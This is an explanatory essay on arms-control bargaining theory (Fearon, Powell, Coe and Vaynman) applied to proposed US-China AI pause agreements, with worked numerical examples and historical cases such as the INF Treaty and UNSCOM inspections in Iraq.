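# How verification and enforcement capacity affect bargaining power in AI pause and arms-control agreements

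## What the parties to an arms-control or AI pause agreement exchange

In an arms-control agreement, rival states limit how many weapons they build, where they keep them or which ones they test, and each accepts the limits because the other does. Researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, chiefly between the United States and China. An AI pause is an agreement to stop or cap the development of more capable AI systems for a set time or until set conditions are met.

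Arms-control and AI pause agreements often require a party to give up something it could have used to punish the other side, such as missiles, a technological lead or the power to withhold computer chips, in return for a promise. Whether that is safe depends largely on the party's remaining enforcement capacity, meaning what it can itself do to punish a violation or undo the gains from it, such as rearming, restarting development, withholding chips or using force. Enforcement capacity also affects bargaining power, or leverage, which is how much of what is in dispute a party can obtain, given what each side could get without a deal. A government that scraps its missiles loses protection against cheating and may also have less to trade at the next round of talks.

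Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control its most widely used definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage that Michael Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), they write that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

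That definition doesn't require the parties to have fewer weapons or to trust each other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) thought that two governments would understand each other better if they admitted their distrust. He pointed out that ancient despots hated each other but still kept agreements because they exchanged hostages.

The cooperative definition leaves out the pursuit of advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of great-power agreements, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims that governments pursue, often in the same treaty. In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to a ratio of six to their ten. A mutual limit can therefore disadvantage one side much more than the other. Schelling saw this as a problem particularly of narrow agreements,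 and argued that the biases cancel out more as the parties add measures to a package.

### Why the agreement has to enforce itself

When someone breaks a commercial contract, the injured party can sue, and the state will enforce the judgment. States have no equivalent authority to enforce their agreements with each other. Robert Bowie, then director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, wrote in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of Daedalus, that even if the International Court had the authority to find that a great power had violated an arms agreement, it could not effectively enforce the ruling. He also argued that Washington and Moscow would not create an agency strong enough to coerce them both. The injured side therefore has to rely on what Bowie called "self-help".

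An agreement between great powers lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it. Theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Bowie applied the idea to the Soviet Union. He took its record of broken treaties seriously and advised against relying on its good faith, but he did not conclude that agreement was impossible. He expected the Soviets to pursue their interests as they saw them, so he recommended designing terms under which compliance served those interests better than evasion.

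When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time, without a signed agreement or inspection rights. Each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling regarded that expectation as the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement, signed or not. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

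A tribunal is still useful, for instance for settling what an ambiguous clause means, but Bowie wanted the parties to keep the right to judge suspicious evidence for themselves. A court may have to rule that a violation is unproven, and the other side, still suspicious, may then start cheating in self-defence. If the suspicious side can instead announce a counter-measure and offer to drop it on receiving proof of compliance, the suspected party has a reason to supply that proof. Bowie also suggested letting any party withdraw at short notice without giving a reason. He admitted that this makes leaving easier, but argued that a legal promise would not restrain a government that thought its security was in danger.

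An agreement is hardest to make self-enforcing when it changes what the parties will later prefer. Suppose a government gives up its weapons in return for a guarantee of safety. The other side may be sincere when it signs, but a year later it faces a weaker neighbour and has less reason to keep its word. If the first government foresees this, it refuses to sign. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to the dispute fails because one of them will later have both the power and the reason to break it.

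### Seeing a violation, being able to answer it, and being willing to

Arguments about arms control tend to concentrate on verification, which means collecting evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping an agreement. Bowie complained in 1960 that people were demanding "foolproof" inspection, a standard no system run by human beings could meet. He thought inspection only had to deter cheating, by making the risk of discovery high enough that a rational government would not try it.

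But the risk of discovery deters cheating only if discovery has consequences. Bowie said that before signing, each party should ask whether it would be better off than with no agreement if everyone complied, and whether it would be in more danger than with no agreement if the other side cheated. To answer the second question, he considered how likely the other side was to evade detection, how far the violation would upset the military balance, whether and how quickly the victim could restore it, and what the violator would suffer.

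These questions reduce to a rough inequality. Let *G* be what a party gains from a violation that nobody answers. Let *s* be the chance that the other side sees the violation in time, *w* the chance that it is willing to respond, and *L* the loss that its response would inflict. Cheating is a bad bet when

*s × w × L > G*

The table works this through with invented numbers, for a violation that would gain the cheat 10.

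| Situation of the injured side | *s* | *w* | *L* | Cheat's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has kept all its means of response | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 |
| Has given up half of them | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 |
| Has given up half, but inspectors miss nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Has kept them all, but is reluctant to act | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 6.4 |

A party that cheats expects to lose by it only in the top row. If a party trades half its means of response for perfect inspection, the other side can still expect to break even by cheating. That is a poor bargain, though it may look like a good one during negotiations because both sides can point to an inspection regime without gaps.

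The terms being multiplied affect one another. A government whose only remaining response is drastic may have a large *L* but a very small *w*, because it will hesitate to wreck the whole agreement over a modest breach. Bowie's example is the Korean Armistice. When the Communist side obstructed the inspectors, the other parties were reluctant to end the armistice over it. When the Communists also brought aircraft into North Korea in violation of the armistice, the United States responded by suspending some of the restrictions on bringing new weapons into the South. The armistice survived this limited response.

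The gain from cheating also grows as the cuts get deeper. Ten hidden missiles matter far more when a country has scrapped all its others than when it still has a thousand. Bowie and Schelling both made this point, which implies that more disarmament is not always safer. Donald Brennan, another early theorist quoted by Arms Control Wonk, sensibly proposed judging an agreement overall by whether it reduces existing hazards by more than its control measures add.

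### What an AI pause would limit

An AI pause would chiefly limit training, the process in which a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over data to produce a model. Ideally the parties would limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop them. Negotiators therefore usually count compute: the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Counting compute is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developing a leading system takes thousands of them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

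Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This ceiling is low enough that it would have ruled out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was already public when they wrote. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴.

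Very few firms make such chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the main examples: Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design them, while TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China manufacture them. Inspectors could therefore count new chips where they are made. Alexander says Washington and Beijing could easily establish joint control over this supply. That may be physically true, but joint control is a large political concession by Washington, because while it lasts Washington cannot decide alone to withhold chips from China.

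Compute also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the monitoring threshold. This is why they would restrict research as well as training. Alexander shares the concern, arguing that once someone can train a dangerous system on an ordinary university's hardware, no agreement between distrustful parties can work, because anyone might be hiding a few machines.

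### The two fullest proposals

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says the two countries take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability, and hold it in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. According to Axios' *First look*, the group calls this a "verified slowdown". Semafor describes it as a temporary pause, and Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls it an arms-control deal.

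In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team proposed a stricter draft agreement. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the team defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce limits on training, track chips, restrict research and try to bring in every other country. The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against states that defied it, and could escalate to disrupting their AI projects. The team concedes that the political will for this does not yet exist.

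Under either proposal, the two countries would make different sacrifices. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the downsides of their draft. Alexander says China might plausibly accept Plan A because it is behind in the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Both governments would reveal where their chips are and receive time and the other's restraint. But the United States would also give up a lead that it may not be able to recover if the agreement collapsed, so it has more reason to consider what it could still do after a collapse.

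### What a negotiator has to settle

Anyone who has to negotiate an agreement of this kind, or judge one, faces these questions, and the answers to the early ones constrain the rest:

1. What does a concession do to later bargaining? This depends on each party's outside option, which is what it can expect if there is no agreement or if it leaves one.
2. How much inspection can each side accept? Inspection that is open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets or targets. This is the transparency-security trade-off.
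3. What can inspectors check in an AI pause, and what would a government have to open to them? Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches, along with technical and political barriers for some activities. The hardest thing to rule out is a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the inspectors.
4. Can the injured side answer in time? A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, made to gain a lasting advantage. The response window runs from its start to the point at which answering it no longer restores the other side's position.
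5. In what stages should the parties exchange their concessions? And would a guarantor, a third party that undertakes to protect a disarmed side or punish a violation, really act?
6. Which means of punishment should stay in the agreement? One candidate is snapback, a clause that restores earlier penalties without a new agreement. Another is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy, or force the destruction of, the compute the other built under the agreement.
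7. How have comparable promises fared, both where one side had disarmed and where enforcement lapsed or a party withdrew?
8. Who holds the leverage in a pause between the United States and China?
9. What can a party safely give up, and on what conditions?

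## Working out what a concession costs in later bargaining

A government asked to give something up needs to know what it can obtain afterwards, when it is weaker and the other side knows it. The best tools for estimating this come from political scientists' work on why states go to war.

Fighting is costly, so for any war there ought to be a settlement that both sides would have preferred. Fearon (1995) starts from this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). This is each party's outside option, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

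If one party's chance of winning falls from 50 to 30 per cent, a fight is worth only $10 to it, and it can no longer credibly refuse an offer of $15. A party that loses enforcement capacity therefore loses bargaining power, even if nobody ever fights.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a deal inside the range. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that one side misjudges what the other will accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, because one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extends the commitment problem to disputes over indivisible things, such as a holy site. The parties could draw lots for the site, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage, but they have no way to hold the loser to the result.

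The commitment problem can arise even when each side knows exactly what the other wants. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peacetime terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the larger source of danger.

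### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute something that yields 1 a year forever, and both value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's. The stream is worth 10 today (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Either party can force a contest, and the winner keeps the entire stream. The contest could be a war or, more loosely, an unrestrained race to build a decisive technology.

A would win with probability 0.6 and would pay a cost of 1, so its position is worth

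*0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5*

B makes the offers, and A can only accept or force the contest. B therefore offers 0.5 a year, worth 5 in total, which is just enough to keep A from forcing the contest.

B now asks A to hand over a capability that A could have used in the contest. From next year, A's chance of winning will be 0.3, and its position will be worth

*0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2*

B may sincerely promise to go on paying 0.5 a year. But once A is weaker, 0.2 a year will be enough to stop it from fighting, and nothing in the model makes B pay more. The best B can do without relying on a later promise is to let A have the whole yield in the year of the handover. A then receives

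*1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8*

That is 2.2 less than A had before. B has to compensate A for the 2.2 at once, and since A already takes all of this year's yield, the compensation has to come from outside the dispute. Fearon notes that states have often found such compensation: the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. B must also be unable to use its new strength to take the compensation back.

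The table repeats the sum for smaller concessions.

| A's chance of winning after the handover | A's position from next year | Most A can get without a side payment | Shortfall against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | 5 | 5.5 | none |
| 0.544 | 4.44 | 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Without a side payment, A's chance can fall only to about 0.544 in one step. That limit is the value of *p* that solves *1 + 0.9 × (10p − 1) = 5*. Any larger drop leaves A worse off than if it had forced the contest, even if B gives A as much as it can in the year of the handover.

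### What the example assumes

The example assumes that both sides know the odds and the costs, and that neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. The contest settles the dispute for good, and no outside authority enforces anything. A's strength falls within a single year and doesn't recover. The example also assumes that keeping the capability costs nothing, which is seldom true of weapons. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. A government has more reason to trade away its means of punishment if they are very expensive to maintain.

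The size of the shortfall depends most on the assumption that B makes all the offers, which lets B keep everything saved by avoiding a contest. Powell works out a looser limit by allowing the conceding side to keep those savings. Suppose a contest would reduce B's payoff by 1 as well. After the handover, B could expect 6 from a contest (0.7 × 10 − 1), so it would never settle for less, leaving A at most 4. A would then get 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 in all, which is still 0.4 short, but under this limit its chance of winning could fall to about 0.344 before any deal became impossible.

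Procedural rules can therefore help the weaker party a lot. If an agreement lets A propose terms at later reviews, or prevents B from changing the terms alone, A may be able to make a larger concession, provided B can't ignore those rules once it is stronger.

According to Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus the parties save by not fighting. He finds the same condition behind preventive wars, first strikes (a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first), and disputes over things that are themselves sources of power.

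In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He expects neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because a defender has too many ways to hide or protect its weapons and an attacker couldn't rehearse under real conditions. If he is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race might lose badly in trade or influence but can still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government weighing a concession before signing should therefore use the probability that both governments will believe afterwards, because they will bargain on that belief.

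### Strength that a party would lose anyway

In Fearon's 1995 model, power shifts whatever the parties agree, for instance because one economy is growing faster. Negotiators more often face a shift that the agreement itself would cause. Powell shows that both kinds of shift can wreck a deal in the same way, but refusing the deal prevents only the second kind.

If A's chance stays at 0.6 unless it hands over the capability, A can refuse the deal without going to war and keep a position worth 5. But if A's chance will fall to 0.4 next year even without the handover, because B is catching up, A can protect its 5 only by forcing the contest now. If it waits, its position next year will be worth 3, and the handover would reduce that to 2. Discounted to today, the handover reduces the value of A's future position by 0.9, compared with 2.7 if A's chance had stayed at 0.6.

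A party whose advantage is shrinking should therefore be willing to give it up early and accept less in return. This matters in AI, where a rival may narrow a technological lead through its own efforts. This willingness also gives the rival a reason to exaggerate how fast it is catching up. A government that believes the exaggeration will accept too little, so it should make its own estimate of how long the lead will last before it discusses terms.

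The side that is gaining strength also has an interest in solving the problem. Fearon points out that it can give away some of its new power so that the other side has less reason to attack. He sees the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. In the example above, B could give up a capability of its own in the same step. If that left A with a 0.55 chance of winning, A would need no side payment.

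### Conceding in small steps

If one large step fails, states can try many small ones. Fearon's 1996 conference draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that divide territory every year, with each division determining their odds of winning a war the next year. When small transfers cause only small changes in those odds, the states never fight. Each year, the side making the demands asks for the most the other will give up rather than fight.

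The simplest version of his model fits the numbers already used. Suppose A starts with 0.6 of the stake and each side's chance of winning equals the share it holds. The most A will give up in a year is its cost of fighting multiplied by (1 − 0.9)², which comes to 0.01 of the whole stake. A gives up that much every year, never prefers to fight, and has nothing left after 60 years.

A accepts its shrinking shares knowingly. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, they are still worth 5 at the start, the same as a contest. The worst losses fall in years to which A gives almost no weight, since one unit in 30 years' time counts for about 0.04 today. A minister who discounts the future at that rate can approve every step, even though people living in the country 50 years later may regret all of them.

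If the stake didn't add to its holder's bargaining power, B could take 0.1 once and A would keep 0.5 forever. Because it does, A resists more stubbornly and each loss is smaller, but the losses add up to the same 0.1 after ten years and keep growing.

Whether A's losses stop depends on how much each transfer weakens it. Suppose that moving 10 per cent of the stake changes the odds by only 5 percentage points. A's share then falls from 0.6 and settles at 0.3, because A's strength falls more slowly than its holdings and A becomes more willing to resist. If the same transfer changes the odds by 15 points, A eventually loses everything, and would have needed an initial share above 0.7 to avoid this. International relations scholars call the first situation defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

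The simplest case, in which odds exactly match shares, depends on B making all the offers, and Fearon says that another procedure could produce a very different result. But his findings for the other two cases hold, with some conditions on how the bargaining proceeds, for any procedure that lets each side choose to fight in every round.

Concessions also have to be divisible into small steps. Fearon found that war becomes possible when one concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gives up its side of a river that formed its main defence. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. It had good reason to think he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell adds that a small jump shouldn't be enough to cause a war. He calculates that if fighting destroys a fifth of what is in dispute,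 the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war.

Whether a party can make an AI concession gradually depends on which capability it is conceding. A government can transfer or disable chips a few thousand at a time and stop if the other side doesn't reciprocate. It can't do the same with a trained model's weights, the numbers that the model runs on. A rival that has copied the file has the whole model, and nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. A staged exchange that ends with a transfer of weights therefore has the same problem at its last step as a single large handover.

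### Why verification doesn't close the gap

In the worked example, A knows everything, including the odds and B's intentions, and it will notice on the first day if B gives 0.2 instead of 0.5. The shortfall is still 2.2, so the commitment problem exists even with perfect verification.

When B breaks its promise, A's best response is the contest, which is now worth 2. A can protest, publish the evidence and withdraw from the agreement, but B expected all of that when it decided to offer 0.2. Even if inspectors prove the breach beyond dispute, A's bargaining position is just as weak.

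Better information can even bring a fight closer, as Powell illustrates with the approach of the Second World War. Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims in the 1930s and made a series of concessions. As it learned more, particularly after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, it grew more confident that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Clearer knowledge of Hitler's demands would not have produced a settlement Britain could accept.

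Verification helps when it gives a warning before the shift in power is complete. Suppose A is disarming over several months and inspectors find, when A's chance of winning is still 0.5, that B isn't doing its part. A can stop there with a position worth 4. If the inspectors found this three months later, A's position might be worth only 2. The value of an inspection system therefore depends on what the injured party will still hold when the inspectors report. A also needs inspectors to check that B has carried out its side of each step, because otherwise A couldn't make its own steps conditional on B's.

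### What can stand in for enforcement

The shortfall calculation assumes that B will break its promise as soon as it would gain by doing so. Promises between states often last longer than that, and there are reasonable grounds to expect them to. After the handover, B saves 0.3 a year by paying 0.2 instead of the promised 0.5, or 3 in total. Anything that is supposed to hold B to its word must therefore make B lose more than 3 if it cheats.

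Reputation is the reason usually given for why a government would keep an agreement, since one that breaks its word may find that nobody will sign another agreement with it. Fearon allows that reputation can make a statement credible if the parties are likely enough to meet again in sufficiently similar circumstances. This works best for a state that needs many more agreements of the same kind with partners who are watching, and worst when the prize is so large that the winner would no longer need partners. Many advocates of an AI pause believe that superintelligence would be such a prize, so they shouldn't count on reputation to protect the agreement.

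Repeated dealings between two parties can enforce an agreement without a court, because each can respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate later. This works only if the cheated party survives. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each would most like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to an open gunfight. The threat of future retaliation protects neither of them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. This problem is less serious between nuclear powers if Fearon is right that AI will leave their deterrents intact, since both would probably survive to punish cheating, in trade and many other areas.

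A longer future can also make cooperation harder. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon treats cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by enforcement, and argues that the interaction between the two phases undermines the standard view that a long future helps. States have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will bind for decades. Patience also makes agreement harder when power is shifting. If A and B valued next year at 0.99 of this year instead of 0.9, A's chance of winning could fall no lower than about 0.596 in one step, because one generous year would compensate A for very little of what came after. Tingley (2011) built on Fearon's model to study repeated interaction when bargaining strength changes.

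Domestic law and politics can also deter a breach. Fearon lists domestic political punishment among the ways leaders make their statements credible. If voters or a legislature will punish a leader for going back on his word, other governments have more reason to believe him. A ratified treaty with its own implementing law makes that punishment heavier, provided that courts are independent or the leader can lose office. A leader who is perfectly secure at home needs another way to be believed. Domestic politics can also work against an agreement. Powell models a governing faction that goes to war because a victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. A government should therefore ask whether the people who would decide on a breach would also suffer its consequences.

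The most promising reply is that B may not want to cheat even when it safely could. If each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, the two are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Fearon thinks that two states in this position should be able to solve their problem by talking. An AI pause would fit the description if both governments believed that the next generation of systems would endanger whoever built it. B would then gain nothing from a breakout, and A's lost means of punishment would matter much less. If either government believes that it could control such a system and win with it, the calculation in the worked example applies again. A single piece of research on how to control advanced AI could change what either government believes, so a party that relies on mutual restraint should keep some means of response.

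### A test for a proposed concession

Negotiators can turn this reasoning into a procedure for assessing any single item. Exact probabilities are rarely available, but rough ones are enough to show which concessions are far from passing.

1. Value your position if you refuse. Allow for any strength that you would lose anyway.
2. Value your position on the day after the concession takes full effect, assuming that the other side then offers you only what it must. Include whatever capability it gives up in the same step, and leave out its promises.
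3. Add what you will have received by that day and the other side can't take back.
4. If the total is lower than your answer to the first step, the difference is the price of the concession. Ask for it in advance, ask for a matching concession, or make the step smaller.
5. Count a promise towards the price only if you can name what the other side would lose by breaking it, and that loss is larger than what it would save.
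6. Repeat the calculation for the end of the whole series of steps, using a discount rate that you would be willing to defend to your successors. Each of Fearon's slices passes the test when taken alone.

A government can halt training for a year while keeping its chips, its researchers and its right to restart. If its rival verifiably halts too, their relative strength may hardly change, and the government needs little or no compensation for the concession. If it instead ships its chips to sites the rival controls, its bargaining position weakens as soon as they arrive. The rival's promise to return them on request does not reduce this loss unless refusing would hurt the rival more than keeping the chips would benefit it.

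## Deciding how much inspection each side can accept

Admitting inspectors is a concession. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns where the guards and radars are, and the host can't take that knowledge back. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, because often no level of inspection reveals enough to confirm compliance without also endangering the host's security.

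Many theorists think arms control is rare because governments fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a government that wants to prove its compliance could let the other side inspect wherever it likes. They try to explain why governments so rarely do that.

### Too little inspection and too much

In one model, state B could secretly build weapons, and state A wants to stop it. A can offer B a share of what they are disputing, or take a costly action such as war, sanctions or an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm. Inspectors make it more likely that A will notice B arming, but what they learn may also improve A's chances in a conflict.

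An agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A's chance of detecting cheating must be high enough that B would lose by cheating. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose B would gain 10 from cheating, there is a 0.5 chance that A is willing to respond, and B would lose 40 if A did. Under the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, *s × w × L > G*, B is deterred once A's chance of seeing a violation exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 6 to A.

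| Inspection that B allows | A's chance of seeing a violation | What A would get by attacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (A uses satellites and spies) | 0.3 | 4 |
| Visits to declared sites | 0.6 | 5 |
| Visits anywhere at short notice | 0.9 | 7 |

Satellites and spies don't deter B. Visits anywhere would deter B but tempt A to attack, so B would refuse them. Visits to declared sites satisfy both sides. But if B would gain 14 from a violation, perhaps because the weapon is quick to build, A needs a chance of detection above 0.7. Only visits anywhere provide that, and B would refuse them, so no agreement is possible.

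If A gives up enforcement capacity, it also needs a higher chance of detecting cheating. If it surrenders a quarter of its means of response, that chance must exceed 0.67 even when the gain from cheating is only 10. Agreement may still be possible if A gives up the weapons it would have used to exploit what its inspectors learned, because B then risks less by accepting more inspection.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect inspection, A would immediately see B arming and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result doesn't apply to the worked example in the previous section, where perfect verification left A short by 2.2, because in their model A concedes only better terms, which it can withdraw. If A has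 to hand over a capability, cheating leaves it worse off than having no agreement would.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that without an agreement, state B keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because it wants to protect its position in a possible conflict.

### The evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

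Coe and Vaynman tested the theory in three settings, using records of what officials thought about inspection. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which only inspectors could have checked. Britain opposed such inspections partly because it was so poorly armed. It had guaranteed France's security, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing in the guarantee if they saw what one called the "bareness of the cupboard".

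American and Soviet negotiators spent years on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily lose track of them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had by then concluded that their generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than military strength. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

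These records show that officials took the trade-off seriously in private and weren't just using it as a public excuse, but they don't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The INF case is also hard to interpret. The Soviet leadership may have agreed to a treaty because inspection looked less dangerous, or its wish for a treaty may have changed how it saw the danger.

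### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, UNSCOM, was to verify this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council kept a trade embargo on Iraq under Resolution 687. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament.

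The United States was surprised by how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, describes his response. He first ordered his scientists to resume enriching uranium, then backed down when threatened with renewed war. He admitted having the weapons that outsiders already knew about and had the rest destroyed in secret, along with the evidence. His deputy prime minister feared that admitting to more would give the United States a pretext to attack.

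Iraq had therefore destroyed much of what could have proved its compliance. UNSCOM's inspectors had been in the country for four years before they learned about most of the biological weapons programme in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected and Iraq disclosed what it feared he had already revealed. Learning of the programme this way did little to reassure Washington about what else the inspectors might have missed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* examines how much a government with a record of cheating should reveal.

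Inspection was dangerous for Saddam personally because the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. As Coe and Vaynman describe, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places of this kind. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

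Washington also weakened the reward for cooperating. On 26 March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq would have to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every Council resolution, and she didn't believe Saddam's intentions would ever be peaceful. Iraq's ambassador replied in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), quoting paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, under which the import ban would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. By 1998 Washington had made it known that sanctions would stay while Saddam remained in power.

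Let *R* be what Iraq would gain if sanctions ended, *q* the chance that cooperating would end them, and *C* the danger that inspection posed to the regime. If nothing else depended on it, cooperation was worthwhile only when

*q × R > C*

As *q* approached zero, even a small risk was enough reason for Iraq to refuse. The United States still had its sanctions and bombers, but they gave it less influence over Iraq because Iraq expected to suffer them whatever it did. Enforcement capacity produces leverage only if the other side believes that complying will end the punishment.

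Coe and Vaynman overstate the evidence when they claim that without the danger from inspection, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse it and there would have been no war. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds this danger most important in the later 1990s and puts more weight on Iraq's belief that sanctions would never end. In August 1991, Saddam was already complaining to advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions were gone, so Washington had some grounds for keeping the sanctions.

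Observers still disagree about whether the inspections worked. Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argued that Iraq had weakened them by repeatedly renegotiating the terms of access. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published shortly before the invasion, judged that they had kept Iraq's capacity for aggression acceptably low. The later discovery that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction supports MERIP's view, although UNSCOM's inspections had ended in 1998 and sanctions deserve some of the credit. But the inspections did not convince the United States as it decided whether to invade. In 2002 its intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. Iraq readmitted inspectors that year, but the United States invaded in March 2003.

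### How inspection terms shift leverage

Identical inspection rights can be an unequal exchange. In the Cold War, Soviet officials could learn a good deal about the United States from its newspapers. American officials thought this put their country at a disadvantage and pressed for inspections, which Soviet officials resisted. The side that has kept more secret reveals more when both open their sites, so it can reasonably ask for something in return.

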